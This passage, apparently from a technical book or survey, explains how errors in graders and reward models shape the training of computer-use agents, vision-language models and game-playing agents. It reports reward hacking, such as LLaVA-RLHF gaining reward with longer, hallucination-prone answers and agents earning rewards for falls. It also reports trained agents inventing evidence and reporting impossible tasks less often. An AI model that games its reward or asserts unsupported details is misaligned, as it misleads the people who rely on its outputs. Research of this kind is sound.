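A wrong verdict in training changes the agent, which can then carry the resulting habit into tasks that the grader would have judged correctly. The error can therefore spread further than a misread X-ray, which harms one patient and which a second doctor may notice.

A grader's verdicts can affect training even without reinforcement learning. Some developers use a grader to select runs for an agent to imitate, so the agent learns to copy any failed run that the grader accepts. In *ANCHOR* (2026), people agreed with such a grader on 87 of 100 runs, and most of the disagreements were over borderline cases.

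In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) used a grader's verdicts directly as rewards. GPT-4o generated tasks from computer screenshots, and an agent called UI-TARS attempted each one many times. Qwen2.5-VL-32B then graded every attempt, and a version of GRPO updated the agent. No person wrote the tasks or checked the rewards during training.

The researchers expected the grader to hallucinate, so they took three precautions. They gave it every screenshot, because judging some tasks requires comparing the screen before and after an action. They withheld the agent's own statements, because the agent might falsely claim success. Finally, they collected four verdicts from the grader and gave a reward only if all four were "success".

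They tested these choices by comparing each grader's verdicts with human labels and by training agents on those verdicts. The last column gives the agents' success rate on tasks in three applications, measured by the benchmark's own scripts.

| What the grader received | Precision | Recall | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 47.5% | 40.4% | – |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
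| All screenshots and the agent's statements | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, four unanimous verdicts | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The agent's statements made the grader accept more real successes, but also many more failures. Among the three trained agents, success rose with the grader's precision and fell with its recall. The differences are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that false positives harm training more than false negatives do.

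Voting had a limited effect because asking the same model again can remove chance errors but not consistent misreadings. If the four verdicts had been independent, a grader that accepts 61.7% of successes would have accepted only about 14% of them four times in a row. It actually accepted 51.1%, so it mostly gave the same verdict each time. It also mostly repeated its mistakes. The published precision and recall imply that voting removed about 40% of the false positives, so most were still rewarded.

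Different models or prompts might share fewer errors. The last row of the CUARewardBench results comes from a vote among three answers, produced with two models and two prompts, that gives a verdict only when all three agree. But the Youtu-Agent team did not test this vote in training, where an agent could still learn whatever behaviour misleads all three.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, Yang and colleagues' full training raised the agent's overall success rate from 17.7% to 20.2%. Part of this training used the benchmark's own tasks, though not its correct verdicts. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to report that. Success on the possible tasks rose from 11.3% to 15.8%, so the published averages imply that success on the impossible ones fell from about 90% to about 70%.

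The agent became less likely to report that it could not do a task. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made it overconfident, or that the grader may have lacked the software knowledge needed to recognise an impossible task. To limit the decline in such reports, they had already included some impossible tasks in training. In the experiment with three applications, an agent trained with these tasks handled 41.3% of the impossible test tasks correctly, compared with 22.1% for one trained without them.

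Another approach is to accept that the grader makes errors and adjust the rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, treated the verdict on a final screenshot as a noisy signal and corrected for the noise. Across three benchmarks, agents trained on the corrected rewards succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often than agents trained on the raw verdicts. A simple correction of this kind replaces the reward r with

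(r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which equals the true success rate on average if the grader's error rates are the same for every behaviour. That condition fails if an agent finds a screen that the grader misreads unusually often, just as it failed for the drawer robot's blocked camera.

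## A chat model trained by a reward model with the same blind spots: LLaVA-RLHF

ZeroGUI's grader mostly repeated its own mistakes when queried again. A related problem arises when the grader and the policy make the same mistakes, which is likely if both started as the same model. Sun, Shen and colleagues encountered this problem while training LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA meant to hallucinate less (*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, 2023). They describe it as the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), already a standard method for text-only chatbots.

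### Three stages of training

The first stage was supervised tuning, in which a model learns to predict the words of sample answers. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's original samples, which were conversations about images. At the time it received only captions and object positions, so some of the conversations described things the images did not show. Sun and colleagues mixed 98,000 of these conversations with 122,000 examples based on human annotations, including yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions.

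The second stage produced the reward model. The tuned model wrote alternative replies in 10,000 other conversations, and crowdworkers chose the better of two. Their instructions put hallucination first, and helpfulness counted only if neither reply hallucinated more than the other. The comparisons cost about $3,000. The reward model was a copy of the tuned model with a new final layer, which gave one number for a whole reply instead of predicting words. It learned by minimising the average of

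−log σ(r(I, x, y⁺) − r(I, x, y⁻)),

where I is the image, x the conversation, y⁺ the reply that people preferred and y⁻ the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that people preferred y⁺. If the scores are equal, this probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13.

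The formula includes which reply won but not the reason. In one example given to the crowdworkers, the deciding error concerned whether a cat's paws were under its chest or in front of it. If the winning reply was also shorter or used different phrases, the reward model could lower its loss by learning to score those features instead.

In the third stage, the policy answered questions about images and the reward model scored its answers. The update increased

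r(I, x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

with β set to 0.1. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the model it started as, which limits how far it can exploit the reward model's errors. Sun and colleagues used only the first question of each conversation, so that false statements in earlier replies could not mislead the policy.

### A grader that missed the policy's errors

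In preliminary runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's starting weights, which came from a tuned model that connected images and text poorly. If the tuned model mistakes a shadow for a dog, the policy may describe a dog, and a reward model that started with the same weights may miss the error. Training on the 10,000 comparisons could correct only some of these shared errors.

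Sun and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but a later experiment suggests how much the two models' errors can overlap. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) had models describe photographs, then asked each model separately whether each object it had mentioned was there. The models denied 44–62% of the objects they had hallucinated and affirmed the rest. A reward model that starts as a copy of the policy has roughly this ability to catch the policy's hallucinations, and training on human comparisons should improve it.

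Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes is one remedy, but Sun and colleagues considered it expensive and were not sure it would help enough. They also tried a larger reward model, which had 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion and took sharper images as input. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality relative to GPT-4, and MMHal-Bench scores answers from 0 to 6, penalizing hallucination heavily.

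| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | – | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Factually Augmented RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

With ordinary RLHF, using the larger reward model led a general judge to rate the answers much higher, but the hallucination score did not improve. Sun and colleagues think the policy had learned to get reward by writing longer answers, which tend to contain more hallucinations.

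### Giving the reward model the facts

Their fix, Factually Augmented RLHF, gave the reward model written information that the policy did not have. This was five human-written captions for each COCO photograph and three human-written explanations of the correct answer for each question from the A-OKVQA dataset. The researchers retrained the reward model on the same 10,000 comparisons with this text included. A reward model that cannot tell a shadow from a dog can still detect that none of the five captions mentions a dog. However, captions leave out many real objects, so the reward model may also learn to penalize correct details.

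Two simpler rules supplemented the score. When a question had a known answer, a correct reply earned 2 extra points and a wrong one earned none. The other rule deducted points for length, about 1.1 per 100 tokens for general questions and 4.5 for requests for a detailed description, but gave a small bonus for length on questions that required complex reasoning.

The last row of the table combines the captions and these rules, so it does not show which of them raised the MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues also used the improved reward model to discard 30–70% of LLaVA's original training conversations. A model trained on the rest hardly improved, which they thought might mean that the reward model was still too weak.

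### Better scores, but as many hallucinations

MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions, each paired with an image, covering eight types of question and twelve kinds of object. Sun and colleagues chose questions that made the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate, so that model's score is unusually low. GPT-4 grades each answer without seeing the image, using a list of the objects in it and a correct answer written by a person. Sun and colleagues checked GPT-4's grades for two models and found that it agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination.

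Answers with a hallucination get 0, 1 or 2 points and answers without one get 3 to 6, depending on how informative they are. A model can therefore improve its average without hallucinating less often.

| Model | Average score | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 1.55 | 76% |
| After supervised tuning, 7B | 1.76 | 67% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | 2.05 | 68% |
| LLaVA, 13B | 1.11 | 84% |
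| After supervised tuning, 13B | 2.43 | 55% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 2.53 | 57% |

Supervised tuning reduced hallucination at both sizes. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores, but the number of answers with a hallucination rose by one or two out of 96. With so few questions, this increase is best read as no change. The higher scores must come from more informative answers, some of which still contained hallucinations.

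POPE's yes-or-no questions give a more favourable result. The published accuracies and yes-rates imply that, on the adversarial version, reinforcement learning lowered the 7B model's false positive rate from about 19% to 13% and its recall from about 80% to 75%. The model became more cautious when asked directly about an object, but not in its longer answers.

One example that Sun and colleagues chose to illustrate their success shows how an answer can become more informative but less grounded. The question is where a photograph was taken. The correct answer says that a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas" suggests an airport in Houston. The tuned model answered that the photograph was taken at the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF placed it in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that the sign gave the airport's name.

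Sun and colleagues present this answer as more helpful. But Houston has more than one airport, and the slogan names none of them. The photograph may well show George Bush Intercontinental, in which case the model guessed correctly and then invented the evidence. The same question appears in the grading instructions for MMHal-Bench, where an answer that declines to name the specific location counts as free of hallucination.

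The paper's example of reduced hallucination is also mixed. The image shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it, and the question asks for the rider's gender. The two earlier models each named a gender. LLaVA-RLHF recognised that the motorcycle was parked, but then said the rider could be a man or a woman.

### Rewards for single words

A single score for the airport answer cannot separate the correct city from the unsupported name. Token-level reward models address this by scoring each token. To train one, *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used a text-only language model to make small changes to correct captions and answers, such as turning one duck into four. The changed words became negative examples and the rest positive ones.

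The resulting model classified 98.6% of tokens correctly, but labeling every token positive would have scored above 95%. It judged whole responses with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for a model trained on the same data to give a single score.

Knowing where the errors were helped more with corrections. The token-level model flagged 25 of 800 captions by GPT-4V. When GPT-4V tried again with the flagged words marked, people judged 12 captions better and 2 worse. Without the marks, 2 were better and 2 worse. Human annotators took 33 seconds to correct a caption with the marks and 111 seconds without them. Fu and colleagues did not use the token scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so these results don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the scores.

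Artificial errors may also differ from the errors a policy makes. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares reward models trained on altered text with one trained on a policy's own correct and incorrect answers. The last scored lowest on VL-RewardBench, at 61.5% compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the others. But when the reward models chose among the policy's captions, it was the only one that reduced hallucination below the level obtained by taking the most probable word at each step. A reward model that scores well on a benchmark may therefore be worse at catching the errors of the policy it trains.

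### Reward models that ignore the picture

Zou and colleagues' judges kept most of their accuracy without the images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found that reward models can learn from their training data to rely little on images. They trained reward models on three collections of preferences about answers to visual questions: POVID, RLHF-V and VLFeedback, whose labels come from AI models. On new examples from the same collection, the models were right 91.4% of the time on average. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered this by only 1.2 percentage points. On examples from the other collections, the models given the images averaged only 68.1%.

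POVID shows how such a shortcut arises. Its rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted, and the inserted text often describes things the question did not ask about. A reward model can learn to reject irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID's own test set but as low as 47.8%, below chance, on another. Length explains only part of the problem, since text-only models remained accurate when preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to be longer.

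Li, Wen and colleagues' remedy is to train a second, text-only reward model alongside the main one and use it to find the comparisons that require the image. Each comparison gets the weight

L_text / (L_text + L),

where L_text is the text-only model's loss and L is the main model's. If the text alone gives a loss of 2.0 and the main model's loss is 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the text-only loss is 0.1 and the main model's is 0.4, the weight is 0.2. This raised the average accuracy on other collections to 78.5% and cost about one point on the original ones.

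They also had the reward models choose the best of 64 answers on three benchmarks. In three of the nine combinations of reward model and benchmark, the ordinary reward models' choices scored lower than answers taken without selection; in one case, the score fell from 43.4 to 39.9. With the weighting, the chosen answers scored higher than unselected ones in all nine combinations. All the ordinary reward models improved the scores on a version of MMHal-Bench, so a reward model with a text-only shortcut can still be useful.

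*BaseReward* (2025) reports that adding text-only preference data improves multimodal reward models. Such data can, for example, teach a reward model to recognise sound reasoning. The danger comes from comparisons that include an image but can be decided without it.

### Learning from a stronger model

Human comparisons are expensive, so many developers now get preferences or sample answers from a stronger model. This avoids giving the grader exactly the same weaknesses as the policy, but the stronger model may describe details that the policy cannot make out. Sun and colleagues warned in 2023 that people who write sample answers do not know what the model can see, so training the model to imitate those answers teaches it to guess.

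*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "supervision-perception mismatch". In the paper's example, the stronger model correctly describes a computer mouse, a green glass object and a floor lamp. A weaker model trained on such descriptions learns that a good description contains many small details. When it cannot make out the real details, it invents others, such as a mirror above the fireplace.

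To test the idea, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 10,000 image descriptions by the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA's F1 score on POPE fell from 85.9%, and fell further as they added data. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the share of descriptions with a hallucination rose from 31.2% to 62.7%. Training on LLaVA's own descriptions left that share almost unchanged, at 30.6%.

The effect is probably much smaller than the doubling suggests. In Wang and Lai's tests, Qwen3-VL's descriptions of AMBER images were about three times as long as LLaVA's, and 60.1% of them contained a hallucination. A student that learned to write at that length would have a similar rate even if each statement were as reliable as before. It may also have copied some of the teacher's mistakes. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image depends less on length, and it rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%.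 Together with the fall on POPE, this rise supports the mismatch argument.

The experiment also tested imitation rather than training on preference labels. A policy that learns from preferences about its own answers doesn't have to reproduce details it would never have written. In Chen and colleagues' own comparison, the share of LLaVA's descriptions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell from 49.0% to 33.6% after training on POVID's preferences, which they class as data derived from stronger models. So feedback from a stronger model can reduce hallucination, even if copying its descriptions increases it.

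### The case for letting a model grade itself

A model that hallucinates can sometimes catch its own errors, because checking is often easier than writing. When LLaVA writes a description, the previous words can lead it to add a clock that isn't there. If it is asked only whether the image contains a clock, it may correctly answer "no". Chen and colleagues removed every hallucinated object that LLaVA denied in this way, which lowered the share of descriptions that mention an absent object from 49.0% to 36.0%.

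Wang and Lai measured how many real objects such a check removes along with the absent ones. They had LLaVA reject the objects it was least sure of and rewrite those parts of its descriptions. When it rejected about a fifth of all mentions, the number of absent objects fell from 431 to 210, and 76 of 1,232 real objects were also lost. Rejecting half of the mentions left only 23 absent objects but removed about a third of the real ones. No cutoff removes all the errors without losing many real objects, because the model is as confident about some hallucinated objects as about real ones. Adding a check of the model's internal activity caught some of these, which suggests that this activity contains information about the image that is missing from the model's "yes" or "no" answers.

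Chen and colleagues turned self-checking into a training method called OSCAR:

1. The model writes a description sentence by sentence, exploring several continuations.
2. It estimates the probability that each sentence mentions no absent object.
3. It also scores the finished description for quality, but the score counts only if every object in the description appears in COCO's labels.
4. The program pairs high-scoring text with low-scoring text, and an update makes the first more probable and the second less probable.
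5. The improved model produces new pairs, and the process repeats.

After three rounds, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 49.0% to 27.6% for the 7B model and from 44.8% to 5.4% for the 13B model. The descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there.

OSCAR only partly grades its own outputs, because the third step uses labels made by people. In single-round tests on the 7B model, the self-check with the same search lowered the rate only to 45.6%, and the label-based score without the self-check lowered it to 44.0%, while using both lowered it to 32.0%. The self-check clearly helped, but most of the benefit depended on combining it with outside information, much as Sun and colleagues' reward model needed captions.

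Some of the gain in such experiments can come from training on a model's own text, regardless of how the grader ranks it. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, one round of training on pairs chosen by a reward model lowered a hallucination rate from 44.6% to 39.0%. Training on randomly chosen pairs lowered it to 41.2%, more than half of that reduction. A random control is therefore important here, as it is with the coin-toss rewards.

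Other self-rewarding methods check whether a description is useful. In *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model first describes an image and answers a question about it. It then answers again from the description alone, and earns a reward for the description if this answer is correct. The method needs questions with known answers, but no second model. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the average score on seven benchmarks to 52.2, compared with 50.7 when training on the same data rewarded only the final answer. On HallusionBench, the score rose from 66.6 to 68.9.

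However, a description that contains the answer can earn the full reward even if it also includes false details that do not affect the answer. The researchers also measured how often the model answered correctly although its description did not contain enough information. For the 7B model, this rate fell only from 10.1% to 9.8%, and it rose on some benchmarks. The result can be worse when the descriptions are not checked at all. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes two self-training methods that taught models to write explanations with hallucinated visual details or no visual details.

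The strongest evidence on self-grading comes from text. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, even in questions it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss because the judges made the same error.

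Yue and Vance then replaced the judge with a measure of the model's own consistency. They sampled many answers from the model before training, then rewarded it during training for giving the most common answer, or for declining to answer when the samples disagreed. On new questions, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and the model declined only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals it knew. An outside judge can therefore introduce a blind spot that the model did not already have.

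Consistency is a less reliable guide for images if a language prior, like the one behind most of the wrong answers in CounterCount, produces the same false answer every time. For example, a model that counts four legs on a three-legged dog in nearly every sample would reward itself for the error.

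## Game-playing agents rewarded for matching an instruction

LLaVA-RLHF described photographs that its output could not change, but an agent in a game changes the picture with every move, so it can steer towards pictures that its reward model scores wrongly. Games are convenient for studying this because the game program records what happened, and researchers can compare that record with the reward. The earlier experiments used CLIP-style reward models, which score how closely an image or a short video matches an instruction and produce no text.

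### Agents that improved on both rewards

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents in two simulated settings. In a house, the agent had to find an object, lift it or put it near another object. On an Android phone, it had to open a particular app. The agents never received the true reward, which the researchers kept for evaluation. The training reward worked like this:

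1. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the current image and a description of the goal.
2. It does the same for a set of other goals that are possible in the same setting.
3. A formula called softmax turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. If s is the similarity for the real goal, its probability is exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(s′/τ), where the sum covers all the goals and τ controls how much small differences count.
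4. The agent gets a reward of 1 if this probability exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.
5. A reward of 1 ends the attempt.

Suppose a screenshot has a similarity of 0.28 to the calculator, 0.27 to the clock and 0.24 to Gmail. With τ at 0.01, the calculator's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or 0.72, so the agent gets no reward if the threshold is 0.9. If the clock's similarity were 0.22, the calculator's probability would be 0.98 and the agent would get its reward. The calculator's similarity is 0.28 in both cases, so the reward depends on how much better the image matches the goal than it matches the alternatives.

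The true reward rose along with the CLIP reward. There was a systematic gap between the two, but Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within the training budget. Increasing the size of CLIP from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the rewards more accurate and the agents more successful. In the phone tasks, the prompt "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and are rarely phrased as commands.

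The evidence is much less favourable on whether an agent learns more from such a reward than from another source of guidance.

### Following a walkthrough

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used longer tasks with several steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding skulls, lasers and long falls. In a Minigrid task, the agent has to touch several objects in the right order in a grid of nine rooms. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the player has to survive while gathering materials.

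These games rarely reward the player, so the researchers added a walkthrough, a list of instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder". The one for Montezuma's Revenge had 97 instructions. In theory, such a list can make learning much faster. Huang and colleagues model learning without intermediate rewards as a random walk, in which the time needed grows with the square of the distance. A distance of 10 then takes about 100 steps, but ten stretches of length 1 take only about 10 steps in total. Real learning doesn't follow this model exactly, but this is why developers want a reward for every instruction.

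They tested two existing reward models, both built on CLIP. Pixl2R scores only the latest frame, while ELLM- scores changes over the agent's recent trajectory (its sequence of states and actions). Each model gives a reward while the similarity to the current instruction is high enough, and moves on to the next instruction once these rewards add up to 2. At a similarity of 0.5, it would move on after four steps, even if the agent had not climbed the ladder.

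### Similar words, different outcomes

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, representing taking a pill, red, and blue. "Take the red pill" might be (10, 3, 0), and a trajectory in which the agent takes the blue pill might be (10, 0, 3). Their similarity is 100/109, or about 0.92, although the agent took the wrong pill. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers whose meanings are less clear, but they can also produce a high similarity for the wrong outcome when most of what two descriptions share is irrelevant to that outcome. Huang and colleagues call this state entanglement.

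The other weakness, composition insensitivity, affects tasks with several parts. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high score for just picking up the tool. An agent told to switch off a machine before repairing it may score well for doing the repair first. The walkthrough orders the instructions, but it can't enforce the order of steps within each one.

To test for both weaknesses, the researchers altered matching pairs of trajectories and instructions so that they no longer matched. They played the frames backwards or changed "do" to "do not". They also joined two pairs, then swapped the order of the trajectories or removed one. The altered pairs still received high scores, even though the researchers had included similar ones as negative examples when they fine-tuned CLIP. The negation test matters least for these games, because walkthroughs don't include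 instructions like "do not climb the ladder". The test with a missing trajectory matters more, because a learning agent constantly produces half-finished attempts.

Reward maps from Montezuma's Revenge showed that agents earned rewards across large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. The agents tended to repeat easy actions, such as moving in the right general direction, and to neglect the well-timed jumps that the instructions required.

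### Worse than a reward for novelty

The comparison agent's only extra reward, called DEIR, was for reaching situations it had not seen before. DEIR contains no information about the instructions. The scores below combine the success rates on all the instructions, so a single lucky run has little effect on them. Their scales differ between games.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
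|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Averaged over the three games, agents with Pixl2R scored 49% below the novelty agent, and agents with ELLM- scored 41% below it. Agents with no extra reward scored only 28% below it. In Minigrid and Crafter, adding either reward model to the novelty reward also made the agent much worse.

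False positives are only one cause. In Minigrid, where the gap was largest, the reward models also missed many real successes, apparently because the game's simple shapes look unlike the photographs CLIP learned from. In Crafter, the walkthrough led towards a diamond and had no instructions for zombie attacks, so even a perfect reward for following it might have lowered the score.

This weakens one of the paper's more striking points. On test examples from Crafter, 98% of the trajectories that the reward models accepted were correct, yet the agents did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to false positives in situations unlike the test examples. This is plausible because the examples came from expert play, and a beginner does things that no expert would. But Crafter is also the game where the instructions themselves did harm, separately from any false positives.

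### False rewards compared with missing ones

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers replaced CLIP with a program that had access to the game's internal coordinates. One version removed some of the correct rewards. Another kept them all but added a small reward of 0.1, given once, at other places on the map. The added rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did, but the amounts of error are hard to compare because the first version removed a percentage of the rewarded places, while the second added rewards to the same percentage of the whole map.

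In a further, more informative experiment in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a door. The learning score is the area under the reward curve, so it is higher when the agent learns sooner. This experiment used a different novelty reward, called RND.

| Extra reward | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
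| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and instruction rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Agents that fell off a cliff close to a target also received the rewards given near it. When the order of the instructions stopped mattering, the agent kept trying to follow the last one, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it.

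Missing instruction rewards do little harm only when the agent has another reason to explore. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only a novelty reward as the extreme case of false negatives, because it gets nothing for following any instruction. Losing every instruction reward lowered the learning score by about 10%, while the two kinds of false positive lowered it by 70% and 92%. But the first two rows of the table show that without a novelty reward, removing the instruction rewards cut success from 100% to zero.

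The novelty agent also learned faster than the one with correct instruction rewards alone. It had found a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope, whereas the other agent was rewarded for following the walkthrough down a ladder and along a conveyor belt. Even accurate rewards for following instructions can therefore slow learning if the instructions describe a longer route.

### Why an over-optimistic reward can trap an agent

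Let V*(s) be the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would earn from situation s. An instruction reward acts as an estimate of this value, h(s). Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and a key worth 1 is five steps away by the ladder. The ladder route is then worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A cliff edge one step away leads nowhere, so it is worth 0, but the reward model estimates it at 0.8. The agent therefore values stepping to the edge at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and prefers the cliff. If the model had failed to recognise the ladder, the agent would have had to find the key by exploring, as it would without a reward model.

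Huang and colleagues base their formal argument on earlier work by Cheng and others, who split the gap between the best policy and the learned one into two parts. One part, called regret, comes from imperfect learning on the modified rewards. The other, called bias, comes from having modified them, and it has an upper bound:

bias ≤ (1 − β)γ × (B₁ + B₂).

Here γ is the discount and 1 − β is the weight given to the estimates. B₁ is the total amount by which the estimates fall below the true values along the best policy's path. B₂ is the total amount by which they exceed the best attainable values in the modified game along the current policy's path. If the estimates are pessimistic, meaning that no estimate is higher than the best next step can deliver, B₂ is zero or negative and the bias is at most (1 − β)γB₁. A single overestimate can break this condition, and B₂ may then grow without a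 simple limit, because a policy that favors high estimates visits more of the places where they are wrong.

The paper's formula doesn't quite support its conclusion that false negatives leave the bound unchanged, since B₁ rises as the estimates fall. The formula does show that B₁ has an upper limit, because no estimate can go below zero, whereas B₂ has no such limit.

A higher upper bound also doesn't always mean a worse agent. A false reward just short of the key might draw the agent towards the key, and the paper acknowledges that rewarding partly correct attempts can sometimes help exploration and that its very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives. The evidence that traps did form comes from the experiments, since the theory only explains how they can.

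### Paying once, and less for frequent matches

The proposed remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), replaces the stream of small rewards with a single payment:

reward = max(1[p ≥ threshold] − frequency, 0).

Here p is the similarity score, and 1[p ≥ threshold] equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The frequency is the share of time steps in games played by the previous version of the policy at which the score for this instruction reached the threshold.

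Suppose the threshold is 0.7. "Climb the ladder" scored above it in 40% of earlier steps, often while the agent was doing something else, and "grab the key" did so in 1%. A score of 0.8 now gives the agent a reward of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 for the ladder instruction and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 for the key instruction. A score of 0.6 on either gives no reward. After one reward, the reward model moves on to the next instruction, so the agent can't get more by staying where it is.

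The researchers set the threshold from examples of correct play, so that at least 90% of correct attempts should pass. This limits false negatives, but the number of false positives still depends on how highly the model scores failed attempts. If a half-finished attempt scores as high as a complete one that passes, it will pass too.

| Game | Reward model | Original | With BiMI | With BiMI and novelty |
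|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma | Pixl2R | 0.142 | 0.162 | 0.267 |
| Montezuma | ELLM- | 0.150 | 0.156 | 0.279 |
| Minigrid | Pixl2R | 12.4 | 37.5 | 57.7 |
| Minigrid | ELLM- | 19.4 | 33.6 | 56.2 |
| Crafter | Pixl2R | 9.4 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Crafter | ELLM- | 10.8 | 9.4 | 13.1 |

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid and helped a little in Montezuma's Revenge, where it gave far fewer rewards for falls. In Crafter it lowered the scores by 15% and 12%. The single reward alone had raised them slightly, so the subtraction of frequency must be responsible. A Crafter player has to drink water repeatedly to survive, but BiMI reduces the reward for an instruction the more often the agent appears to fulfil it, whether the matches are false or the action needs repeating.

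Agents rewarded only by BiMI still scored lower than agents rewarded only for novelty in all three games. Adding BiMI's vision-language reward to the novelty reward raised scores by 53–60% in Montezuma's Revenge, made little difference in Minigrid and lowered scores by 34–44% in Crafter.

### A coarse reward can still help

In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call similarity rewards "fuzzy", meaning that the rewards capture the rough sense of a task but get details wrong. They used ten simulated robot-arm tasks and, unlike Baumli and colleagues, also gave most of their agents a correct reward of 1 for real success.

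Agents given only the correct reward succeeded in 37% of tests on average, and agents given only a similarity reward never succeeded. Adding a small similarity reward from LIV, a vision-language model designed for robots, to the correct reward reduced success to 28%. With ordinary CLIP instead of LIV, success was 38%, so the harm depended on the model.

The reward's effect also depended on the task. LIV's reward raised the success rate from 60% to 80% when an arm only had to reach a position, but lowered it from 50% to zero when the arm had to open a door. A policy trained only on the similarity reward moved the gripper to where it would end up after opening the door, without touching the handle.

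FuRL corrects the reward in two ways. Two small networks adjust the image and text embeddings so that frames from successful attempts score higher than frames from failures, and later frames of a success score higher than earlier ones. For a successful frame and a failed one, the loss is

max(0, r(failed) − r(successful) + δ),

where δ is the margin by which the successful frame should lead. This requires at least one success, which an arm stuck in the wrong place never achieves. FuRL therefore has another agent, trained only on the correct reward, take turns with it during each attempt. Once the pair has collected enough successful examples, the first agent carries on alone.

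Taking turns raised average success from 28% to 54%, and correcting the reward as well raised it to 76%. A version of FuRL without the pretrained embeddings did worse than the full method but better than the correct reward alone, so the vision-language model contributed part of the gain. No method learned to insert a peg or to pick up and place an object, tasks that require several steps in sequence.

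### Why the studies disagree

Task length explains part of the difference. Finding an object or opening an app is a single goal, and one image often shows whether the agent has succeeded. In a walkthrough, a false match does further damage by moving the reward model on to the next instruction while the agent is still stuck on the previous one. Huang and colleagues note that earlier successes with such rewards in Montezuma's Revenge were limited to individual parts of the game.

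The form of the reward probably also matters. Baumli and colleagues' agents got at most one reward per attempt, and only if the image matched the goal better than it matched the alternatives. Pixl2R and ELLM- repeatedly rewarded approximate matches. BiMI makes their rewards more like the one that worked in Baumli and colleagues' house and phone tasks, and most of its improvement came from giving the reward only once.

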